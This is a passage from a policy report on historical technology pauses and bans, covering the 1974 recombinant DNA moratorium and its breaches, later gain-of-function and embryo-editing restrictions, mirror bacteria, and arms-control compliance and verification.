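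A biologist who broke the pause in secret, however, would have lost most of the reward. Academic biologists gain from an experiment by publishing it, and publishing one of the deferred experiments would have exposed the breach. Journals could refuse the paper, and funders could refuse the next grant. A Chinese foam maker had more to gain from cheating, because he could sell his product without telling anyone how he had made it.

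The technique was also new, and few laboratories had mastered it. Boyer and Cohen, who had developed it, signed the letter, as did other leaders in the field. Anyone starting out was likely to need materials or advice from people who had asked for the pause. Researchers also had their own safety to consider, since an escaped germ would probably infect laboratory workers first.

Biologists could also see that the pause would be short, and it left them plenty of other work to do. Cook-Deegan compares it to a motor race in which drivers hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. He doubts the drivers would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines. He thinks scientists complied at first because they were worried, and later because they realised that a breach could turn the public and Congress against the research. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer,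 2024) likewise treats shared norms as important to governing any technology. But those norms had to hold for only seven months in 1974 and 1975. The rules that followed lasted longer, and the potential rewards of the research were growing.

### The uncertified plasmid

In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin, the hormone used to treat diabetes. The UCSF team wanted to use pBR322, a plasmid their colleagues had designed to make cloning easier. NIH's committee provisionally approved it in mid-January, but scientists were not allowed to use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, who had recently arrived from Germany, heard of the committee's approval by telephone and started work.

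Ullrich and others learned on 4 February that the plasmid was not yet certified. They made no new clones after that, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had. By early March Ullrich had confirmed that the clones included the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. After the head of his laboratory spoke informally to an NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The team repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April, and announced its success on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

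A reporter for *Science* revealed the breach in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the team had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action. But in 1995 a federal judge in a patent case found that the researchers had knowingly broken the rules after 4 February and that their published data came from the uncertified plasmid. The university appealed, and Cook-Deegan notes that several facts remained in dispute.

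The breach endangered nobody. Tests soon showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it that July. Even so, the case is evidence that good intentions are not enough to ensure compliance. NIH's committee met only every few months while the competing laboratories worked around the clock, and the official system did not uncover the breach.

NIH could be harsher, as when it held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, for five months while investigators looked into a missing agreement. The investigation found that Thomas had followed the rules, even though he thought the dangers were imaginary. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper approval. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

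### The Cambridge moratorium

Scientists had decided how much risk was acceptable without the agreement of people living near their laboratories. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a facility for the riskier experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called scientists before the city council and told them to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room could not follow their abbreviations.

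On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

Meanwhile, a board of residents examined the evidence. According to Cambridge Day, its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that they heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the work could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then made almost all of the board's recommendations law in February 1977.

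The residents reached a conclusion close to that of the scientists at Asilomar, which suggests that excluding the public in 1975 had not greatly distorted the technical judgment. But the residents also made the rules binding within the city. NIH could enforce its guidelines only through funding, whereas Cambridge City Council (1977) placed duties on any institution that proposed to use the technology there. When the Swiss-based company Biogen announced plans for a Cambridge plant in 1980, the council reconvened the board to consider manufacturing too, according to McKibben (1980).

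### What the scientists left out

The Asilomar statement deals with accidents and does not mention biological weapons. The organisers had kept them off the agenda, partly because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already banned them. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, so the universal compliance of 1974 was limited to scientists working openly. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 included biological weapons on its agenda.

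Historians writing around the anniversary also stress that the public debate was much wider than the conference's. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that talk of "genetic engineering" was already widespread in the early 1970s. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how people also asked whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether scientists would go on to engineer human beings. The conference largely put off these questions and concentrated on laboratory safety, where molecular biologists could claim expertise, and this made agreement easier.

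Commercial work continued throughout. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. At first, the NIH guidelines bound only scientists with NIH money. Other federal agencies later agreed to apply them to the research they funded, according to Congressional Research Service (1982), but the guidelines still did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, and none became law. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, which kept them on good terms with regulators and neighbours.

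Fear was receding by the time Congress might have acted. Biologists had found that bacteria exchange genes in nature more than they had assumed, and the first cloned genes had drawn attention to the benefits. NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978 and revised them about every three months after that. The Asilomar statement had promised looser rules if the evidence was reassuring, although critics could say that scientists had loosened rules that were inconvenient to them. Scientists might not have accepted the strict rules of 1976 if they had expected them to be permanent.

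### Did the pause prevent accidents?

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. The absence of epidemics during the strict years is weak evidence that the experiments were safe, because the precautions may have prevented them. The years after 1978 provide better evidence, because scientists did far more experiments with far less containment and the feared diseases still did not appear. The risk from ordinary gene cloning was therefore probably small from the start.

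Some of the reassuring evidence was available even in 1974. Millions of people had received SV40 by accident in the 1950s, in contaminated polio vaccine, and Singer wrote in 1977 that there was no sign of any related illness. But this was evidence about the virus, not about gut bacteria carrying its genes. NIH scientists later tested that kind of danger directly, in a P4 laboratory, by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli*. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer this experiment, among others, and containment had made it possible to do safely.

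The pause may still have been reasonable, because the scientists who proposed it could not have known the result. It delayed a limited set of experiments by months and gave biologists time to design weakened bacteria and agree on precautions. The guidelines probably slowed research more than the pause did. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its human insulin work to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, to find P4 facilities.

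Cook-Deegan thinks rigid laws in the 1970s would have been a serious mistake, given how useful the research proved and how small the hazards were. This argument is persuasive for most of the work that the 1976 guidelines allowed, but less so for the experiments they prohibited, such as putting the gene for botulinum toxin into bacteria or cloning DNA from the smallpox virus, because scientists have done far fewer of these and have kept them under tight control.

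## Have later pauses on biological research held?

Since the 1970s, biologists and governments have tried to stop three other kinds of work: experiments that make germs more dangerous, pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, and building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Most scientists seem to have complied, apart from one breach in China. But the pauses on germ experiments applied to fewer laboratories than many people assumed, and nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so scientists have given up little by avoiding that work.

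| Restriction | Whom it binds | What it stops | How long it lasts | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-flu pause, 2012 | Nobody legally; 39 researchers signed | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | One year (planned: 60 days) | The researchers' own decision |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Recipients of federal money | Strengthening flu, SARS or MERS viruses | 38 months (planned: 12) | A new review process |
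| US suspension, 2025 | Recipients of federal money | Making any germ or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways | Still in force in late November 2026 | – |
| National bans on edited pregnancies | Everyone in the countries concerned | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Usually no end date; the US clause needs regular renewal | – |
| Call against mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody, unless funders or governments adopt it | Creating a mirror bacterium | Until evidence shows it would be safe | – |

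### The bird-flu pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu that people occasionally catch from poultry. By 2012 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with NIH money, had just produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations might let the virus start a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape or that someone would copy the method, and in December 2011 the US government asked that the details not be published.

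The following month, 39 flu researchers, including both teams, announced a sixty-day pause on work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They would also stop experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to a news release reprinted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The researchers carried on testing strains that emerged in nature.

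The flu researchers were already convinced that their experiments were worthwhile, whereas the biologists of 1974 had wanted the hazards studied first. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* said later that year that the flu researchers had wanted time to explain the benefits and the safety measures. They extended the pause so that governments could review laboratory conditions. The article argued that, after almost eight months, some countries had finished their reviews and their scientists should resume work.

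Researchers ended their pause on avian flu transmission studies in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter announcing the decision, they argued that a strain able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks". Scientists in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, still had to wait for their funder's rules, which came the following month.

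No breach of the pause came to light, and it delayed a small group of experiments by about a year. It did not keep the original results secret. The American advisers changed their minds in March 2012, and both papers had appeared by June with their methods included.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. As many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* links the next pause to these accidents. None of them involved an experiment to strengthen a virus, but they made it harder to assume that a strengthened virus would stay in the laboratory.

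"Gain of function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Because that includes much of ordinary biology, the US government chose a much narrower target. *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. In a set of answers published that November, the government explained that computer modelling and work on isolated viral genes could continue. Projects already under contract had to stop, but the government only asked scientists with existing grants to stop.

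NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. According to *Nature*'s report on the end of the pause, the number later rose to 21, and NIH let ten of them proceed, which left eight on flu and three on MERS. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Even the narrow definition had included work that few critics wanted to stop, and some of the early exemptions were for adapting the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists must modify either the virus or the mice to test a vaccine in them.

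Officials expected to finish a new policy within twelve months but took more than three years, partly because the pause began before anyone had settled the criteria for ending it. Minutes from NSABB (2014), the government's biosecurity advisory board, show that its members were raising "questions and concerns" five days after the announcement.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a case-by-case review. A funding agency identified proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen and sent them to a committee in the department, which weighed the benefits against the risks and advised the agency whether to fund them. By 2021 the committee had considered only three projects. It accepted two, which let Kawaoka and Fouchier resume their flu work. Critics thought three was far too few and blamed the funders, who decided what the committee saw.

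### Who decided what counted?

The best-known dispute over the definition concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth answered that the viruses were not known to infect people and that it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. NIH agreed that the pause did not apply, on condition that the scientists stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original.

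In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. But the case shows the weakness of a definition based on what scientists "reasonably" expect, because the people who know an experiment best usually want to do it, and the outcome may surprise them.

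Congress and the Biden administration responded with a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

### A much wider suspension

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ended American funding for such work in China and other countries whose oversight the government considered inadequate. Its definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin, not just three viruses, if the research could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. These include greater harm or transmissibility,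 a wider range of hosts, drug resistance, and the revival of an extinct germ.

Including drug resistance alone brings a lot of routine science under the pause. To learn how tuberculosis bacteria survive an antibiotic, researchers often grow resistant bacteria and look for the mutations responsible. By the summer NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, compared with 18 projects on the first list in 2014. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

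NIH staff disagreed about how to apply the definition. The agency's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those its scientists judged harmless. NIH said in a statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that its principal deputy director had told them this judgement was inappropriate and had ordered a temporary pause for every project on the original list. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, complained in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were delaying work on treatments and diagnostic tests.

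The replacement policy was due by 2 September 2025 but appeared more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for experiments that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. Experiments that only "could potentially" do so may get money after a review board concludes that they do not belong in the prohibited group. Scientists who unexpectedly produce a dangerous result must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

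How the policy applies depends on how reviewers read those phrases. Under the policy, a project has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would give it a "non-trivial likelihood". This means more than a remote technical possibility, but experts need not be confident that the outcome will happen. The policy calls the review board independent, although the funding agencies set it up and it only makes recommendations to them. Reason (2025) had pointed out that putting oversight outside the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress.

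Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the bird-flu experiments, welcomed the flexible wording. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that halting the research they cover would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Both could be right, since wording flexible enough to cover an unforeseen danger will also cover studies that pose no danger.

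Little has changed so far for the suspended scientists, because a review process that has not started has the same effect on them as a ban. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged in 2025 stay paused until NIH issues its own requirements, which were due on 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the projects as paused and told the school's researchers to keep watching for guidance.

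### Whom a funding rule reaches

Like NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, a funding pause binds only those who take the money. It does not cover a company that pays for its own experiments or a foreign laboratory with other funding, though American law generally would not apply to the foreign laboratory anyway. The 2014 announcement could therefore only encourage researchers without federal money to pause their work too.

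In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed eight in ten of the mice infected with it, while the early strain alone killed all the mice infected with it. NIH officials said they would have expected to hear about the plan beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to tell the NIH, although NIH grants had helped to develop some of the tools.

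The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must now check all its projects, whoever funds them, and report the dangerous ones every year. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and are warned that refusing may count against them if they ever apply for federal money. A separate law also restricts some experiments at private American laboratories. It requires anyone who keeps certain listed germs to register and to seek approval for some of the riskiest work.

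Stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, according to a footnote in the policy. Trump's order had set a deadline of 1 November 2025 for a strategy on privately funded work, including a proposal for any legislation it needed. The policy was published nine months after that deadline and left the subject to a working group.

### Editing embryos without starting a pregnancy

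Most countries that restrict the editing of human embryos do so at a much later step. A scientist can use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to change a gene in a newly fertilised egg. Later generations can inherit the edit only if the embryo is taken out of the dish and develops into a person. A successful edit then reaches nearly all of that person's cells, including sperm or egg cells.

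The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the rules of 106 countries in 2020. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. Eleven countries expressly permitted laboratory work with edited embryos and 23 prohibited it, while most had no specific policy.

British law allows scientists to edit human embryos for research but not to place them in a womb. In 2016 the fertility regulator allowed Kathy Niakan's team in London to edit donated embryos on condition that it destroyed them within fourteen days. By disabling a gene called *OCT4*, the team showed that human embryos need it to develop properly. The research may help to explain some miscarriages.

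Since the 1990s, the US Congress has refused to fund research that destroys embryos, but scientists in most states can edit embryos with private money. They cannot use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, because a clause in the FDA's budget has barred the agency since December 2015 from considering applications for such trials. Under the clause, officials must also treat any application as never received, so the usual thirty-day wait before a trial can begin never starts. Congress has kept renewing the clause, which would otherwise lapse.

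Its wording covers any "heritable genetic modification", including a treatment that may not have been its main target. Mothers with faulty mitochondria, the structures that power cells, can pass on a fatal disease. Doctors can move the parents' genetic material into a donated egg with healthy mitochondria, which carry a little DNA of their own. Britain legalised the method in 2015, and in 2025 a team in Newcastle reported eight births, with no sign of mitochondrial disease in the children so far. American clinics cannot offer the treatment, although it leaves the genes in the parents' chromosomes unaltered.

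### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He worked with couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third child was born to another couple in 2019. Fertility clinics could already prevent infection by washing the father's sperm, so the children faced the risks of editing for very little medical benefit. Neither twin had the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and He's data suggested that their cells did not all carry the same changes.

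Chinese rules from 2003 forbade such pregnancies but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, after finding that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. The colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo faces up to seven years in prison.

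Several scientists abroad knew something of He Jiankui's plan, and some tried to talk him out of it, but none alerted the authorities in time. The experiment became public when *MIT Technology Review* found documents from the trial and He released videos about the twins. The need to publish had helped to enforce the 1974 pause, but it did not deter He, because he appears to have expected admiration.

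The nearly universal condemnation and the punishment that followed may have discouraged imitators. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. There have been no confirmed births from edited embryos since the three from He's experiment. Secret births are possible, since parents and doctors would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

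### A ten-year moratorium and the companies

In 2019 a group of scientists that included Paul Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter, called on governments to forbid pregnancies with edited embryos for perhaps five years but leave laboratory research alone. In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium. They argued that embryo editing was unsafe and met no pressing medical need. Cutting an embryo's DNA can delete large pieces of a chromosome, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have healthy children by testing several embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

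The organisations represent people who edit the cells of living patients, so the moratorium would barely restrict their members' work, while another scandal over gene-edited babies could hurt them. The people who volunteered to hold back were therefore mostly not the ones who wanted to start pregnancies with edited embryos, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

Several companies were raising money for embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics in New York and Bootstrap Bio in California had similar ambitions. Their strongest medical case is for the few couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease, since embryo testing cannot help them. Preventive said it would not move to pregnancies unless research showed that editing was safe. *The Wall Street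 Journal* reported that the company had considered the United Arab Emirates as a location.

A company could do all the laboratory work that American law permits and then open a clinic in a country with weaker rules. The budget clause would restrict the company only if it treated patients in the United States. Parents could travel to the clinic, as they already do for other fertility treatments, and bring the child home.

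### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions, and a bacterium built entirely from these would be a mirror organism, though none exists.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Several of them, including Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells and abandoned the goal. They argued that the immune system recognises and breaks down germs with molecules shaped to fit ordinary ones, so many of its defences might fail against a mirror bacterium, much as a right hand does not fit a left glove. Outside the body, the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect or digest it,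 and it could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. If it also spread, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across the world.

All of this is inference, because testing it directly would require making the organism. A mirror bacterium might grow poorly on the limited food it could use, and some immune defences do not depend on handedness. Adamala's group replied that it would need to grow only modestly if hardly anything killed it, and that an error could be irreversible. They thought making one was at least a decade away and would take a large, expensive effort. They asked scientists and funders not to pursue it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

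Few biologists have defended making the organism itself. The debate of 2025 and 2026 has been mainly about the steps before it:

| Step | Where the work stands | Why scientists want it |
|---|---|---|
| Short mirror proteins and pieces of DNA | Chemists make them routinely | Drugs that the body's enzymes cannot easily break down |
| Mirror enzymes that copy DNA and RNA | Laboratories have made several | Longer mirror molecules for research and drugs |
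| Mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins | Nobody has a complete one | Cheap production of long mirror proteins |
| Ordinary living cell assembled from non-living parts | Nobody has done it | Understanding how cells work; biotechnology |
| Mirror bacterium | Nobody has done it | Possibly factories that ordinary viruses could not infect |

Making a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, is the most disputed step. In 2022 Ting Zhu's team in China chemically assembled a mirror enzyme of 883 amino acids and used it to make the three long RNA molecules of a mirror ribosome. A bacterial ribosome also has more than fifty proteins, so making a complete mirror ribosome is still very difficult.

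Supporters of a halt at this point argue that a working mirror ribosome would remove the biggest obstacle to building a mirror cell. Chemists now have to join short pieces to make long mirror proteins, whereas a mirror ribosome could make every protein the cell needs. Scientists could then use what other laboratories had learned about assembling ordinary cells, research that no government is likely to ban. Only a few groups have the skills to build a mirror ribosome, so this stage would also be easier to monitor than later ones.

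Zhu argued against such limits in *Nature* in September 2025. A mirror ribosome in a test tube is not alive, cannot reproduce and is still very far from a living cell. Enzymes can't easily digest mirror proteins, so drugs made from them could last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions. In Zhu's view, restricting the tools now would give up these benefits to prevent an organism that may never be feasible.

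His argument is strongest for the mirror molecules that chemists already make, but Adamala's group did not want to stop those either. It is weaker for the mirror ribosome. Most mirror drugs that companies have tried in patients are small enough to make by chemistry, so halting work on the ribosome would mean losing future medicines rather than present ones. That loss is hard to estimate, and it will grow once laboratories and investors depend on the ribosome.

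The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to its list of dangerous outcomes. It does not mention mirror ribosomes, so reviewers would have to decide whether building one "could potentially" lead to a mirror organism, and sensible experts might well disagree.

### The price of stopping early

An early step in research can usually lead to many different results. A resistant tuberculosis strain may help chemists design a better antibiotic, and a mirror ribosome may be useful for making medicines. But someone who transfers an edited embryo to a womb is almost certainly trying to produce an edited child, so a ban at that step stops little else. Restricting an earlier step therefore blocks more harmless work and gives more people a good reason to ask for exceptions.

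When a restriction covers only a late step, scientists can keep improving the techniques used in earlier ones. Niakan's experiments were harmless in themselves, but similar research around the world has taught biologists how to edit embryos more accurately and how to spot the damage. A clinic that broke the law today would probably do a better job than He Jiankui did in 2018, and could find more parents willing to try. With mirror bacteria, even one breach may be too many, so some biologists would restrict research several steps earlier, although that would mean losing a useful tool.

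## Why did some restrictions hold and others fail?

In the cases so far, bans aimed at similar stages had very different results. Armies soon broke the 1899 ban on using gas shells, but none is known to have fielded the blinding lasers outlawed in 1995. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme under a ban that covered every stage from development onward, while eight countries destroyed their declared chemical weapons under another such ban. The stage may still matter, but something else must explain differences this large.

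### Counting the cases by stage

An appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's study lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Each entry has a short verdict. Grouped by what the rule restricted, the verdicts are:

| What the rule restricted | Entries | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
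| Any use of the weapon | 16 | 7 successful, 3 failed, 3 unknown, 3 in between |
| Some uses only | 3 | 2 failed, 1 mixed |
| Development, production, stockpiling and use | 4 | All "generally successful, with some exceptions" |
| Testing | 1 | Generally successful, with some exceptions |
| Deployment | 7 | 6 successful, 1 collapsed after the Cold War |
| Spread to other countries | 4 | 2 generally successful, 2 with some success |
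| Production, possession or quantity | 8 | 4 successful, 4 short-lived or collapsed |
| Submarines (a proposed ban) | 1 | Failed, because states never ratified it |

Full-chain bans seem to do best, with four successes out of four, compared with seven clear successes among the thirteen use bans whose outcome is known. But with only four cases, there would be about a one in twelve chance of seeing four successes even if full-chain bans succeeded no more often than use bans. The comparison also applies a looser standard to full-chain bans, since all four succeeded "with some exceptions". Applying that standard to use bans adds two more successes and raises the chance to nearly one in four.

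The verdicts are Scharre and Lamberth's judgements, and some entries could go in a different row. They class the 1907 rule on bombing undefended towns as a ban on use, although it let armies bomb defended ones. Moving it to the row for partial rules would give that row four entries and still no clear success. The treaties that made Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia and Africa nuclear-free could count as a fifth full-chain ban, since they forbid members to develop, make or possess nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call these treaties successful, but the members had no nuclear weapons to give up when the treaties opened for signature.

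The verdicts also date from 2022, and five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty since then. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear forces a success. But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the latest of these treaties.

The main difficulty, which more data would not remove, is that states choose what to ban and mostly choose weapons of little military value. In a publication sceptical of arms control, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile governments will ever limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". On this view, full-chain bans may do well only because governments accept them for weapons they have already lost interest in. The American decision to give up germ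 weapons and the superpowers' disposal of their gas shells fit this view. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because the superpowers also limited their long-range nuclear missiles, which they valued highly.

The institute adds that Washington is usually reluctant to accuse others of cheating because it fears damaging the negotiations. If so, compliance was worse than the record suggests. Both superpowers' silence about radioactive leaks after 1963 supports this.

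The full-chain bans on chemical and biological weapons also came decades after the Geneva Protocol banned their use. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements often build on earlier ones, so part of the credit for the later treaties may belong to the use ban. The appendix therefore cannot show which stage is best to restrict. It does give some support to the narrower conclusion that rules allowing some uses of a weapon do worse than rules allowing none.

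### What makes a ban desirable and feasible

Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern with two broad conditions. First, states must want the restriction after weighing the weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Second, the restriction must be workable, which depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can follow it, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many countries have to take part.

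They draw partly on an earlier list by Sean Watts, who thinks weapons are harder to restrict if armies have already deployed them widely, or if military hospitals already know how to treat the wounds they cause.

Whether a restriction is legally binding seems to matter little. The Australia Group has no binding treaty, but since 1985 its members have restricted exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons. The superpowers also held back from deploying neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, though they had no formal agreement to do so.

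Complicated rules can work, but mostly in peacetime and between two parties. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union set many detailed limits, and officials had years to argue over what they meant, whereas a submarine captain in wartime had only minutes to decide how the rules applied.

One argument for restricting an earlier stage is that a ban on production and stockpiling leaves armies without the weapon when a war starts. On this view, restraint over gas, submarines and bombing might have been easier if armies had not already owned the weapons. Finland's slow return to landmines supports this. But the argument assumes that governments would have accepted such a ban, and most of them refused to give up submarines.

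### Can others see a breach?

A government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, so letting inspectors in should reduce mistrust. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do this because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles can also see how best to attack it.

In their model, one country could arm in secret and a rival rewards it for not doing so. Leaving aside the discount for time, the country has no reason to cheat if:

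(p + d × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

p is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon before the rival reacts, and d is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

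More monitoring is needed when the weapon is worth more to the cheat. As an example with invented numbers, let S be 20, p be 0.2 and k be 5. A 19 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter a cheat who values the weapon at 60, but the chance has to be 69 percent if the value is 100.

Opening more sites to inspectors raises the chance of detecting cheating, but it may also reveal so much that the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. Governments can agree only if some level of openness is high enough to expose cheating but low enough to be safe. The model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. Governments could then allow perfect monitoring, which would leave neither side militarily worse off than without an agreement and save both money.

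Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the Iraqi case, Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden earlier work and presumed it was hiding more.

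Between the world wars, Britain refused the inspections that broad arms limits would have required, because inspections might have revealed its weaknesses. France would not accept limits without inspections, because it feared that Germany would rearm. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

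The theory also helps in deciding which stage to restrict, because an earlier stage can be easier to check than a later one. The plants that make the uranium or plutonium for a nuclear bomb are usually large, slow and few in number. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller and quicker job, which engineers could do at many military bases and disguise as work on ordinary explosives. Inspectors would therefore need much wider access to enforce a ban on building the weapon than a ban on making its material.

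Many of these restrictions held or failed partly because of how easily violations could be detected. Air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11, while the Soviet Union's Biopreparat used vaccine work to hide its germ-weapons program. Biologists subject to the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments would have had to publish a forbidden experiment to benefit from it. Khrushchev's fear of foreign inspectors and the American rejection of the germ-weapons protocol in 2001 also fit Coe and Vaynman's argument that states avoid arms control when the necessary monitoring would reveal too much.

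Detection deters violations only if someone is able and willing to respond. Everyone at Ypres could see the chlorine, and unrestricted submarine warfare was no secret, but this visibility prevented neither. Italy used gas openly against Ethiopia, which had none to use in return.

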